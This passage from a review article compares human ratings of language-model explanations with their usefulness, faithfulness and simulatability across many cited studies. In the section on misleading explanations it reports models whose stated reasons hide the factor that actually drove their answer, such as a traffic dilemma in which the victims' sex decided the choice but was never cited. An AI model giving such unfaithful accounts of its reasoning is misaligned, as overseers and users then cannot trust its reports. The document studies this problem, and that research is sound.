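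The title is also too strong. Raters found valid reasoning in 49.0% of the human explanations for ECQA, more than for either model, and the human explanations raised the classifier's accuracy to 94.5%. The best-rated of the three sources was therefore by far the most useful, partly because the people who wrote the explanations knew the correct answers. The experiment does show that one source of explanations can have much better ratings than another without being more useful.

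Agreement between the raters was modest. For the generated ECQA explanations, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43 to 0.48 for validity but only 0.15 to 0.19 for factual correctness, so the gap in validity is more credible than the gap in factual correctness. For the human e-SNLI explanations, alpha for validity was −0.06. Since 77.2% of the answers were "yes", this means that pairs of raters agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 65% expected by chance. Kunz and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the uneven quality of the human explanations. The flaws in human explanations may also be more debatable, whereas bad generated explanations tend to fail obviously, for instance by arguing for the wrong label.

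### Can invented content help?

Kunz and colleagues suggest that the result could be due to information the answer-and-explain model made up. Raters flagged new information more often in this model's explanations, and 63.7% of the explanations flagged for new information were factually incorrect. Raters score explanations with such content lower, but it might still give the classifier useful context.

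In their example, a question asks how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake, and the option is "painful memories", which is wrong. The explanation-only model wrote "Painful memories is not a feeling", which is reasonable but mostly reuses words from the question and the option. The answer-and-explain model wrote "A person who is in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person." This is nonsense as an explanation, but the words "fear" and "embarrassed" might lead the classifier to better answers.

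The researchers leave this idea for future work, and there is another possible cause. The answer-and-explain model learns to predict labels, so its wording may hint at the label it predicted. A classifier trained on its texts could learn which phrases tend to go with "refute", regardless of what the sentences mean. On ECQA, the model also used only 4,436 different words, compared with 7,946 for the explanation-only model, which would make such patterns easier to learn. Kumar and Talukdar's test could help decide between the two. If random explanations written for the same label helped the classifier just as much, the invented context would not explain the benefit.

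Usefulness also depended on the classifier's training. A classifier trained only on human explanations got 25.3% of ECQA questions right with the explanation-only model's texts and 23.1% with the other model's. It would have done better with no explanation, because it had learned to rely on explanations that were usually right. A classifier trained only on generated explanations scored 40.6% with the explanation-only model's texts and 46.9% with the other model's, so the explanations with worse ratings were clearly more useful to it.

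### Human explanations as help for models

Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, applied the same standard to explanations written by people. They argue that the value of an explanation lies in how much it helps a model to predict, and they tested five collections with two language models, T5 and BART. These are the results for T5. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the model's errors that disappeared when it had explanations both in training and at test time:

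| Dataset | Accuracy without explanations | Explanations at test time only | Explanations in training and at test time | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% | 97% |
| COSe, newer version | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% | 50% |
| COSe, older version | 69.5% | 64.5% | 87.8% | 60% |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% | 80% |
| ComVE | 88.0% | 52.7% | 94.9% | 58% |

Explanations that people rate poorly can help a model. COSe's explanations got poor ratings in ACORN, but they raised a model's accuracy by 18 to 20 points after it was trained to use them.

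Yao and colleagues rank the collections by adding two changes in accuracy, both measured against accuracy without explanations. The first is the change when explanations are provided only at test time, and the second is the change when they are also provided in training. For the older version of COSe, these are −5.0 and 18.3 points, for a total of 13.3. The totals for e-SNLI and ComVE are −15.7 and −28.4, and both collections rank below COSe with either T5 or BART. However, human raters in the RExC study gave COSe's explanations the lowest scores of the three.

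COSe scores higher than the other two largely because of how the score is calculated. T5 already got 90.7% of e-SNLI right without explanations, so explanations could add at most 9.3 points. They added 7.4, which removed a larger share of the errors than explanations did in COSe. The negative totals reflect the models as much as the explanations, because they come from models that were trained without explanations and then given them at test time. Yao and colleagues suspect that these models had trouble with negation, which is common in explanations for "neutral" pairs and in ComVE.

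The explanations probably often helped the models just by giving away the answer, as human explanations usually do by Hase and colleagues' estimates. This fits Yao and colleagues' own results, in which models trained with explanations did worse than ordinary models when the explanations were missing, and hardly improved with more training data. These results suggest that the models had learned to take answers from the explanations rather than work them out. Yao and colleagues warn that people may not consider an explanation good even if it scores high on their measure.

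### Why a classifier is a poor stand-in for a reader

A classifier can use patterns of wording that people would never notice, and a sentence is no less useful to it for being absurd. A person would learn nothing about archaeologists from the remark about bad people. But people can fill gaps in a short explanation from their own knowledge, while a small model may need everything stated explicitly.

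A more recent experiment found an even sharper contrast between the text that helps models and the text people like. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on questions about events that overlap in time. The training answers came with one of four kinds of text: reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, a summary of that text, an explanation written afterwards, or short correct steps produced by an algorithm. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text led to the highest accuracy in three of the four models, and the algorithm's steps generally led to the lowest.

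One hundred people, 25 for each kind of text, then rated five examples from 1 to 5. Their preferences were nearly the reverse. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text scored 3.46 and the algorithm's steps 4.84 for whether readers could follow each step without confusion. Readers rated their frustration at 4.58 with the reasoning text and 2.42 with the algorithm's steps. Length may explain some of the reversal, since long texts give a model more to learn from but tire a reader.

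Explanations meant for people need to be tested on people to see whether they are useful. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that neither a model's accuracy nor the similarity of its explanations to human ones was a good predictor of how useful the explanations were to people. Concise explanations and those with new information tended to be more useful, but these qualities were hard to estimate without human raters.

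### What explanations added to the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking study, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) measured both what people thought of explanations and what they did with them. Each of 208 people recruited online judged eight claims, such as that a satanic-themed hotel was opening in Texas. For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict (true or false), its certainty as a percentage and an explanation. They could also click to read the two pieces of evidence the model had used. Half the verdicts were wrong.

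The researchers first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true. In trial sessions, however, people concentrated on the evidence and largely ignored the model, so the final study asked whether they would use the model's verdict or do more research. Participants had up to five minutes per claim. This question measures whether people rely on the model at the right times, not whether they know if the claim is true.

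Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation. One group got reasons for the verdict. Another got reasons for the model's uncertainty, generated by the method that Sun, Warren and colleagues developed. The control group got a sentence that only restated the verdict and the certainty.

A decision was appropriate if the person used a correct verdict or declined to use a wrong one. Since half of the verdicts were correct, the share of appropriate decisions follows from the first two rows of the table:

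| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for uncertainty | Restatement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Appropriate decisions | 68.3% | 69.6% | 68.7% |
| Usefulness of explanations (1–7) | 5.12 | 4.98 | 4.70 |
| Helpfulness of explanations (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Trust in the system (10–50) | 33.9 | 33.4 | 32.0 |
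| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The groups made almost equally good decisions, and they did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdicts, or in trust or confidence. But both groups with real explanations rated them as significantly more helpful "in determining how reliable the system was" than the control group rated its restatements. They were no better than the control group at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones.

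The control group read sentences like "The AI system has judged this claim to be False, with 31% certainty" and rated their usefulness 4.70 out of 7 on average, only 0.42 lower than the best group. Like the empty restatement in the truck example, these sentences only repeated what was already on the screen. A usefulness rating of nearly 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that an explanation was useful.

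People read less of the evidence when they had explanations. Without explanations, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. The explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading without making decisions worse, which could help someone with many claims to check. People still named the evidence as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source, and the explanations for 51.8%. Some used the explanations to find faults, and one wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

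People who trusted the system more used its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.425) and were somewhat more likely to base decisions on its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and use of the verdicts within each of the three groups. The groups' averages were too similar for the overall correlation to be positive if all three of these were negative, so at least one of the results must be wrong. The published version in Sun's thesis repeats the numbers but renames the trust scale "subjective reliance".

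Warren and colleagues argue that access to the evidence may have kept the explanations from misleading people. This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because every group had the evidence. The study also used only eight claims and had enough participants to detect medium-sized effects but not small ones. The group with reasons for the verdict used wrong verdicts 4 points more often than the control group, and a larger study might find that this difference is real.

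### Following advice and judging it

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants each made 20 decisions. They saw a table of facts about a person and predicted whether that person earned above a certain income or, in another version, whether a student passed a class. They had no separate evidence to check. They also saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

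Explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions significantly more often, but much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong. About 30% of participants were more accurate than GPT-4o when they saw only its prediction, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% in the two conditions with persuasive explanations, although these differences could be due to chance.

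Making people follow advice more often can improve their decisions without helping them tell good advice from bad. Suppose a model is right in 80 out of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a reader follows it in 80% of the cases where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong. The reader makes 64 + 10 = 74 correct decisions. If an explanation raises these rates to 90% and 70%, the reader makes 72 + 6 = 78 correct decisions, although the gap between the rates shrinks from 30 points to 20. If the model were right only half the time, the same change would reduce correct decisions from 65 to 60.

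Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, a barely significant gain. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. The paper warns against concluding that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

Explanations helped much more on reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 72.5% of the questions right when they saw a language model's explanations and 48.5% when they saw only its predictions. The model alone got 60%, so people with explanations can't have just copied its answers. Participants also rated these explanations highest for understanding and clarity. The reported statistics imply only about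 80 participants, but a gap of 24 points is large.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Readers can't do this with the student predictions, because the facts in the table don't determine whether a particular student passed. Warren and colleagues' participants could check the explanations, but they could also get the answer directly from the evidence, which left little for the explanations to add.

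### Being liked, helping a decision and describing the model

Sun treats plausibility, utility and faithfulness as separate parts of an explanation's quality. Plausibility is how much people like the explanation, which depends on the text and the reader. Utility is whether it helps someone decide well, which also depends on how often the model is right, what the reader could have worked out alone and what else they can check. Faithfulness depends only on the text and the model's process.

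An explanation can help someone decide well without being faithful. Suppose again that a model labels the truck pair "entailment" only because of the wording of the hypothesis. The explanation that leaning over a truck implies touching it will still help a reader who is unsure of the label, because it is a good reason for the right answer. Similarly, PolitiFact's journalists helped raters reach verdicts without describing any model.

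A faithful explanation of that label would be that sentences like "A man is touching a truck" usually go with "entailment". Raters would dislike it, and it wouldn't help anyone decide whether the man is touching the truck. But it would be useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the model for the next thousand pairs, because it suggests that the model will give the same label when the man is standing across the street. Ratings may be a poor guide to this kind of usefulness too. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly were better at predicting what the model would do when the input changed.

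## Predicting a model's behaviour from its explanations

Researchers can directly test simulatability, which is how well an observer (a person or another model) can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. The task is too easy if the observer predicts the same output that the explanation is about and the explanation reveals it. In newer tests, the observer therefore predicts the model's output for a counterfactual input, which is a changed or related input, and researchers run the model to check the prediction.

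Researchers can check the prediction against the model's response to the second input. Unlike a test of faithfulness, this doesn't require them to know why the model gave its first answer, or to plant a reason for it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* was the first paper to apply this test to free-text explanations, and it compared the results with plausibility ratings.

### A BLT in Casablanca

In the paper's main example, GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a sandwich with bacon) in Casablanca. Its explanation is that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and bacon is pork. The explanation is coherent and factually correct, so raters would probably score it well. It also suggests that GPT-4 would answer yes for any other kind of pork. But GPT-4 answers no when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.

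The researchers score an explanation in two ways. Simulation precision is how often predictions based on the explanation come true:

precision = follow-up questions predicted correctly / follow-up questions for which the explanation allows a prediction

Suppose an explanation allows a reader to predict the model's answers to five of eight follow-up questions, and the model gives the predicted answer to four of those five. The explanation's precision is 4/5 = 0.8, and the three questions without a prediction don't count.

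Simulation generality is how varied the predictable questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of predictable follow-up questions

An explanation needs to apply to varied questions and lead to correct predictions of the model's answers. The explanation that humans don't eat meat would apply to more varied questions than the explanation that Muslims don't eat pork, but it would produce many wrong predictions if the model's answers reflect that most humans do eat meat. Across the explanations in the study, the scores for these two qualities were practically uncorrelated.

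### Why the task was framed as entailment

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and on choosing the more helpful of two replies to an online post. The models either reasoned before answering or explained their answer afterwards. They also wrote the follow-up questions, ten for each StrategyQA explanation and six for each choice of reply.

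People disagreed about when an explanation was enough to predict the model's answer to another question. One explanation was that a monkey wouldn't outlive a human, because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. The follow-up question was whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some people thought they could predict the answer, since the model evidently compares lifespans. Others thought they couldn't, since the explanation doesn't mention turtles or sharks.

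To make the task less subjective, the researchers asked people whether the model's answer and explanation entail an answer to the follow-up question. If not, the question counted as unpredictable. People had to accept the model's claims even when these were false, and could use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. For example, one explanation was that Asian black bears can use chopsticks because omnivores can. Since pigs are omnivores, a person following the rules would predict that the model will say pigs can use chopsticks too.

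Under these rules, a person who knows that pigs are omnivores has to assume that the model has learned this too. If it hasn't, the person's prediction may be wrong even though the explanation was accurate.

Three people judged each follow-up question, after scoring at least 9 out of 11 on an exam. Cohen's kappa between them was only 0.504 for StrategyQA and 0.265 for choosing between replies. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other (0.486 and 0.296). The researchers therefore used it in place of people for the second task, although this standard is easy to meet when people agree so little.

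### Defending an answer the model had not chosen

As a control, the researchers took StrategyQA questions that the model had answered correctly and made it defend the opposite answer. Precision was 38.2% for these explanations, compared with 83.4% for its normal ones. Random guessing would give 50%, so the forced explanations misled people about what the model would do.

The test can therefore detect explanations of answers that a model wouldn't give. But the forced explanations all supported wrong answers, and raters who knew the right answers would also have rejected them. The control doesn't show that the test can distinguish faithful from unfaithful explanations of correct answers.

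These are the precision scores for normal explanations:

| | StrategyQA, reasoning first | StrategyQA, answer first | Replies, reasoning first | Replies, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Whether the model gave its reasoning or its answer first made little difference. On average, answering first was slightly better for StrategyQA and slightly worse for the replies, though the paper's text reports the reverse.

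The researchers describe a precision of about 80% as low, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have predicted the answers with no explanation. The models answered 75.9% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly, so anyone who always predicted the correct answer would have matched them that often. Average precision was 79.8%, so the explanations may have added very little, though the comparison is rough because the follow-up questions may have been easier or harder than the originals.

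### Precision and plausibility

The paper's central result is that the plausibility ratings had almost no correlation with precision. People rated the StrategyQA explanations for plausibility by answering "yes", "moderate" or "no" to whether each one justified the correct answer, which they could see. Every question had four explanations, one from each model in each order. The researchers calculated the correlation between precision and plausibility within each question, then averaged these correlations. The average was +0.012. The correlation between different raters' plausibility scores was +0.388.

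Noisy ratings alone can't easily account for such a low figure. Random error does shrink correlations, but by a predictable amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of plausibility × reliability of precision)

Reliability here is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing, so it is 0.388 for a single plausibility rating. The paper doesn't report the reliability of precision, which may be low because only about six follow-up questions per explanation allowed a prediction. If it is 0.2 and the true correlation is 0.5, the observed correlation should be 0.5 × √(0.388 × 0.2) ≈ 0.14, more than ten times the 0.012 the researchers found. For a true correlation of 0.5 to appear that small, the precision scores would have to be almost pure noise.

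The design also relies on correlations over only four items, which are very unstable, with a standard deviation of about 0.58 by chance alone. Averaging over many questions helps, but the paper gives no margin of error for the average. With 100 questions, that margin would be about 0.11 either way.

The four explanations also came from two old, closely related models with similar precision, which left little variation for raters to detect. Including the forced explanations, which were bad by both standards, would probably have produced a clear correlation. The result therefore suggests that ratings can't be used to rank explanations of roughly similar quality by how well they predict behaviour, but it doesn't rule out that ratings could reveal a large difference.

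The rating question matters too. Raters knew the correct answer, so they would mark down the explanation about omnivores and chopsticks, even though a reader could use it to correctly predict that a model with this belief will make the same mistake about pigs. Some of the gap between precision and plausibility arises because a false explanation can still help people predict a model's behaviour. Raters who didn't know the answers might have produced a higher or lower correlation.

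The researchers conclude that training models on human approval may not make their explanations more precise. This seems right for the kind of approval they measured, because the rating question gives raters no reason to favour an explanation that predicts the model's other answers.

### Summaries and medical advice

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to longer outputs in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Since nobody could predict the exact wording of a summary, they had GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into separate points. For a new article, student annotators checked whether the article contained what each point referred to, and whether the model's new summary included it. Precision is the share of points that appear in the new output.

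Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions, depending on whether the explanation came before or after the output. Agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa) averaged 0.54 for the summaries and 0.74 for the medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that explanations help people predict summaries but that there is much room for improvement for medical suggestions.

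The contrast may have more to do with how specific the explanations were. The researchers told the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract. One such explanation is that a summary should include the key event. Almost any competent summary does this, so a reader could have predicted it without an explanation. Explanations of medical suggestions named particular symptoms and treatments, so predictions based on them could much more easily be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo also split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% of the others. As in the StrategyQA study, the researchers did not measure how well people predict without explanations.

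### Measuring what an explanation adds

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes this baseline and reaches a more favorable conclusion. The researchers tested 18 models current in January 2026, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven tabular datasets, with the data turned into short descriptions. The tasks included predicting whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave and whether a person earns over $50,000. The two questions in a pair usually described real cases that differed in at most two features, such as education and years in the job.

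A model answered the first question and explained its answer. A second language model, the predictor, saw this answer and tried to predict the first model's answer to the other question, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers averaged the results over five predictors and calculated the normalized simulatability gain:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

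If explanations raise accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so they eliminate 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain means predictors did worse with the explanations.

Gains were positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table includes the models with the smallest and largest gains:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
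|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

One strength of this design is that predictors couldn't do well just by working out the right answers, because the models were correct only 39% to 67% of the time on average on the six datasets that had right answers.

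Without explanations, predictors often predicted that a model's answer would change when it stayed the same. gpt-oss-20b made this error in 35.4% of such cases without explanations and 18.2% with them. Correcting this bias accounts for part of the gain. Stronger predictors had less of the bias and gained less, so the score depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. Explanations raised accuracy from 79.4% to 84.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, a normalized gain of 23%, and from 65.0% to 76.9% for Qwen3-32B, a gain of 34%.

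### Explanations written by other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor by drawing attention to the relevant features. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with an explanation of the same answer by a model from a different family. A model's own explanations helped more in every family, by 1.7 percentage points of normalized gain for Gemma 3 and up to 4.3 for GPT-5.

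In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet's stressed her low salary and junior position for her age and education. In the second question, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer when they had that model's explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other model's.

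Such cases are the exception. For GPT-5, the normalized gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other models, so these substitutes provided 88% of the benefit. In the other families they provided 91% to 95%. Some substitutes may well describe the original model accurately, since models that give the same answer often do so for the same reason. But most of the gain doesn't depend on a model having special knowledge of itself.

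The paper attributes the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge. A simpler account is that a model that gives weight to salary will tend to mention salary when justifying an answer and to use it again in the next case. Its explanation would then predict its behaviour without reporting how it reached that particular answer.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors who had it were wrong. The share of question pairs with such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, and was 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

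In one of these cases, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that staying on course "is generally preferred over swerving". When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and cited a similar principle. Both models spared the women each time, and neither explanation gave the victims' sex as a reason.

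Someone rating GPT-5.2's first explanation would see a respectable principle that supports the answer. The flaw appears only when the second answer is known.

The figures of 6% to 15% include cases in which the predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation, so they are not quite rates of deception. Each model also answered each question only once, so some of its answers may have changed by chance. From repeated runs of Qwen3-32B, the researchers calculated that its inconsistency alone limited the normalized gain to 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so chance explains some of the failures but probably not most.

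The gain also varied widely between tasks. Across all models, it averaged 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for the traffic dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4%, so predictors would have done better without its explanations.

### People as predictors

All the predictors in that study were language models, and people may benefit less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions from StrategyQA, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be due to chance. By the formula above, the normalized gain is 5%.

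Volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, a striking increase given that their accuracy hardly changed. Some of the increase could come from seeing each question a second time. Hong and Roth also describe cases in which a volunteer first predicted correctly, then changed the prediction because of a convincing but irrelevant detail in the explanation.

Explanations helped language models far more than they helped people, raising average accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. Part of this gain may have come from guessing more often, because the models could decline to make a prediction. On the items that people also judged, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random yes-or-no guesses. The fact that an explanation helps a language model is therefore weak evidence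 that it would help a person.

Language models can also predict well while making little use of the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had them predict the labels that text classifiers would give, such as the occupation described in a biography. The researchers chose test items so that each classifier was wrong on half of them, which meant that always predicting the correct label would score 50%. A language model given only the task and the label names scored above 70% on several datasets, so it must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

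Adding explanations of example predictions changed the scores only slightly, whether the explanations were free text, highlighted words or lists of concepts. For the label "dentist", one method listed the concept of scholarship and professors as evidence against the label, while another listed dentistry and teeth as evidence for it. The average score on that set of occupations was 71.2% with either method. A small gain can therefore mean that the explanations contain little information or that the predictor didn't use the information in them. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the classifier's errors and using several predictors.

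### Prediction as a sign of faithfulness

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. A printout of the model's weights is an exception, because it would describe the model's process exactly but no person could predict anything from it. The study also relies on the less certain reverse inference, that an explanation is faithful to the extent that it helps an observer make these predictions.

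Suppose again that a model labels the truck pair from the hypothesis alone but cites the man's leaning as its reason. If researchers change the color of the vest or the make of the truck, an observer who believes the explanation will predict "entailment" and be right every time. The observer's prediction will be wrong only when the researchers change the input so that the man is no longer leaning. A high score means little unless the new inputs include some for which the stated reason and other possible reasons would lead to different answers.

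Using real cases makes this harder. The researchers argue that invented changes often produce impossible people, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. But in real data, salary and seniority often change together. If a model relies on seniority and its explanation cites salary, the explanation will still correctly predict many of the model's answers.

Edits aimed at one suspected cause are more informative. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an automated investigator look for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and then test possible causes. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names "max" and "min" may have misled it, or it may have been unable to do the arithmetic. When the investigator renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", the error appeared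 in only 1 of 30 responses, which supports the explanation about names.

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test descriptions of a model's internal activity, including those from natural language autoencoders. A predictor judging whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour did no better with the descriptions than with the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Šekrst and Geld had objected to this gap between identifying a state and explaining it.

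### Useful on average, but hard to recognize

The finding that explanations help predictors is consistent with the finding that ratings fail to track precision. If half of a model's explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 90% and the other half leave it at 70%, average accuracy rises to 80%, a normalized gain of 33%, close to GPT-5.2's. But if raters give both halves the same scores, the correlation between ratings and usefulness is zero.

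The 2026 study collected no plausibility ratings, so it can't show whether raters would do better than this. Its materials would suit such a test well. Raters could score the explanations without seeing the second question, and researchers could then check whether the explanations that misled every predictor got lower scores. This would also avoid the main weaknesses of the 2023 comparison, because the explanations come from 18 models of very different quality and most of the questions have no answer that a rater could look up.

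## Whether readers can tell which reasoning steps mattered

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't judge faithfulness, but they didn't test this experimentally. Five years later, *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested a simpler ability, whether people can identify which sentences in a reasoning text influence what the model writes later. Unlike most rating studies, it had an answer key based on the model's behaviour.

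### Deleting one sentence at a time

To make the key, the researchers chose a sentence in a reasoning text, called the target, and deleted one earlier sentence. They kept the problem and all the other earlier sentences, and had the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the target, they counted the target as dependent on the deleted sentence:

target t depends on sentence c if M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) and M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀) differ in meaning

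Here q is the problem, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the sentences before the target, and M is the next sentence the model writes.

The model ran at temperature 0, always choosing the most probable next token, so any change in the target sentence had to come from the deletion and not from random sampling. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the rest. They checked 200 ratings by hand and found no mistakes. They never deleted the sentence directly before the target, because the model would write the deleted sentence again.

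### The sprint question

The reasoning texts came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which each solved 15 school maths problems. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how many metres he runs in total. The target is the seventh sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences would change the target if it were missing:

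- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

As a hint, they also got the start of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion: "So first, maybe I should find ..."

The correct answer is C. Without C, the model started to plan instead of stating the length of a sprint. B looks like the source of the target because it contains the same number, but that number is also in the problem, so it is still available to the model after B is removed.

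The full test had 50 questions of this kind, each with one influential sentence and three randomly chosen sentences without influence. The researchers preregistered the study and recruited 80 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree and English as their first language. Each person answered every question, giving 4,000 responses, and the best performers earned a bonus.

### Barely better than guessing

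Participants answered 29.0% of the 50 questions correctly on average, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%.

Participants' backgrounds made no significant difference to their scores. People with a science or engineering background scored 28%, compared with 30% for the others. People with a bachelor's degree scored 28%, and those with a master's scored 29%. The 12 people who were unfamiliar with reasoning text scored 30%, compared with 29% for the rest. People who used AI more often did no better. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on a question, and those who took longer were no more likely to get it right.

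Levy and colleagues conclude that the failure is universal and reflects a fundamental limitation. But the same pattern would appear if the questions were close to unanswerable, because nearly everyone would then score near chance, whatever their background.

Accuracy did differ by model, at 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. Something in Qwen-3's texts drew readers towards sentences that had no influence.

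The 29% has a margin of error of about 2 points for these 50 questions alone. The margin is larger for questions of this kind in general, because 80 people answering the same question are not 80 independent tests. If accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin would be about 7 points, and readers might be doing no better than guessing.

### Agreeing on the wrong sentence

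On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. If they had all been guessing, this much agreement on even one question would have been very unlikely, so they must have been responding to something they all saw in the text.

The most common answer was correct on only 10 of these 25 questions, or 40%. The figure is 42% in the paper's abstract but 40% in its introduction and results section, and 40% must be right because 42% of 25 is not a whole number. The most common answer was also correct on 40% of all 50 questions, so it was no more reliable when agreement was strong. Random choices would be correct on about 12 of the 50 questions, and the most common answer was correct on 20, which suggests that the group understood something about the models.

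Kappa compares raters only with each other. If the researchers had marked the same responses against another model's answer key, accuracy would have changed but kappa would not have.

The paper reports no kappa, and "high agreement" here is high only compared with guessing. If 60% of participants choose one answer and the rest split evenly between the other three, kappa is about 0.22, near the bottom of the range Landis and Koch call "fair".

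*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. Four members of the research team, working in pairs, marked which steps in 31 reasoning texts were connected and how, for example as premise and result. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.92. But when the researchers compared the structure of such texts with measurements of how steps influenced each other inside a model, the two did not match. The annotators' task was to describe the text, so the mismatch doesn't make them wrong, but their near-perfect agreement was not evidence about the model's process.

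Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, measured agreement among readers instead of checking their choices against an answer key. They showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and asked which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The researchers reported agreement because correct dependencies are hard to define, and they interpret higher agreement as a sign that a format makes the important step easier to identify. The test with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 shows that this interpretation is risky, because people can agree on the wrong step.

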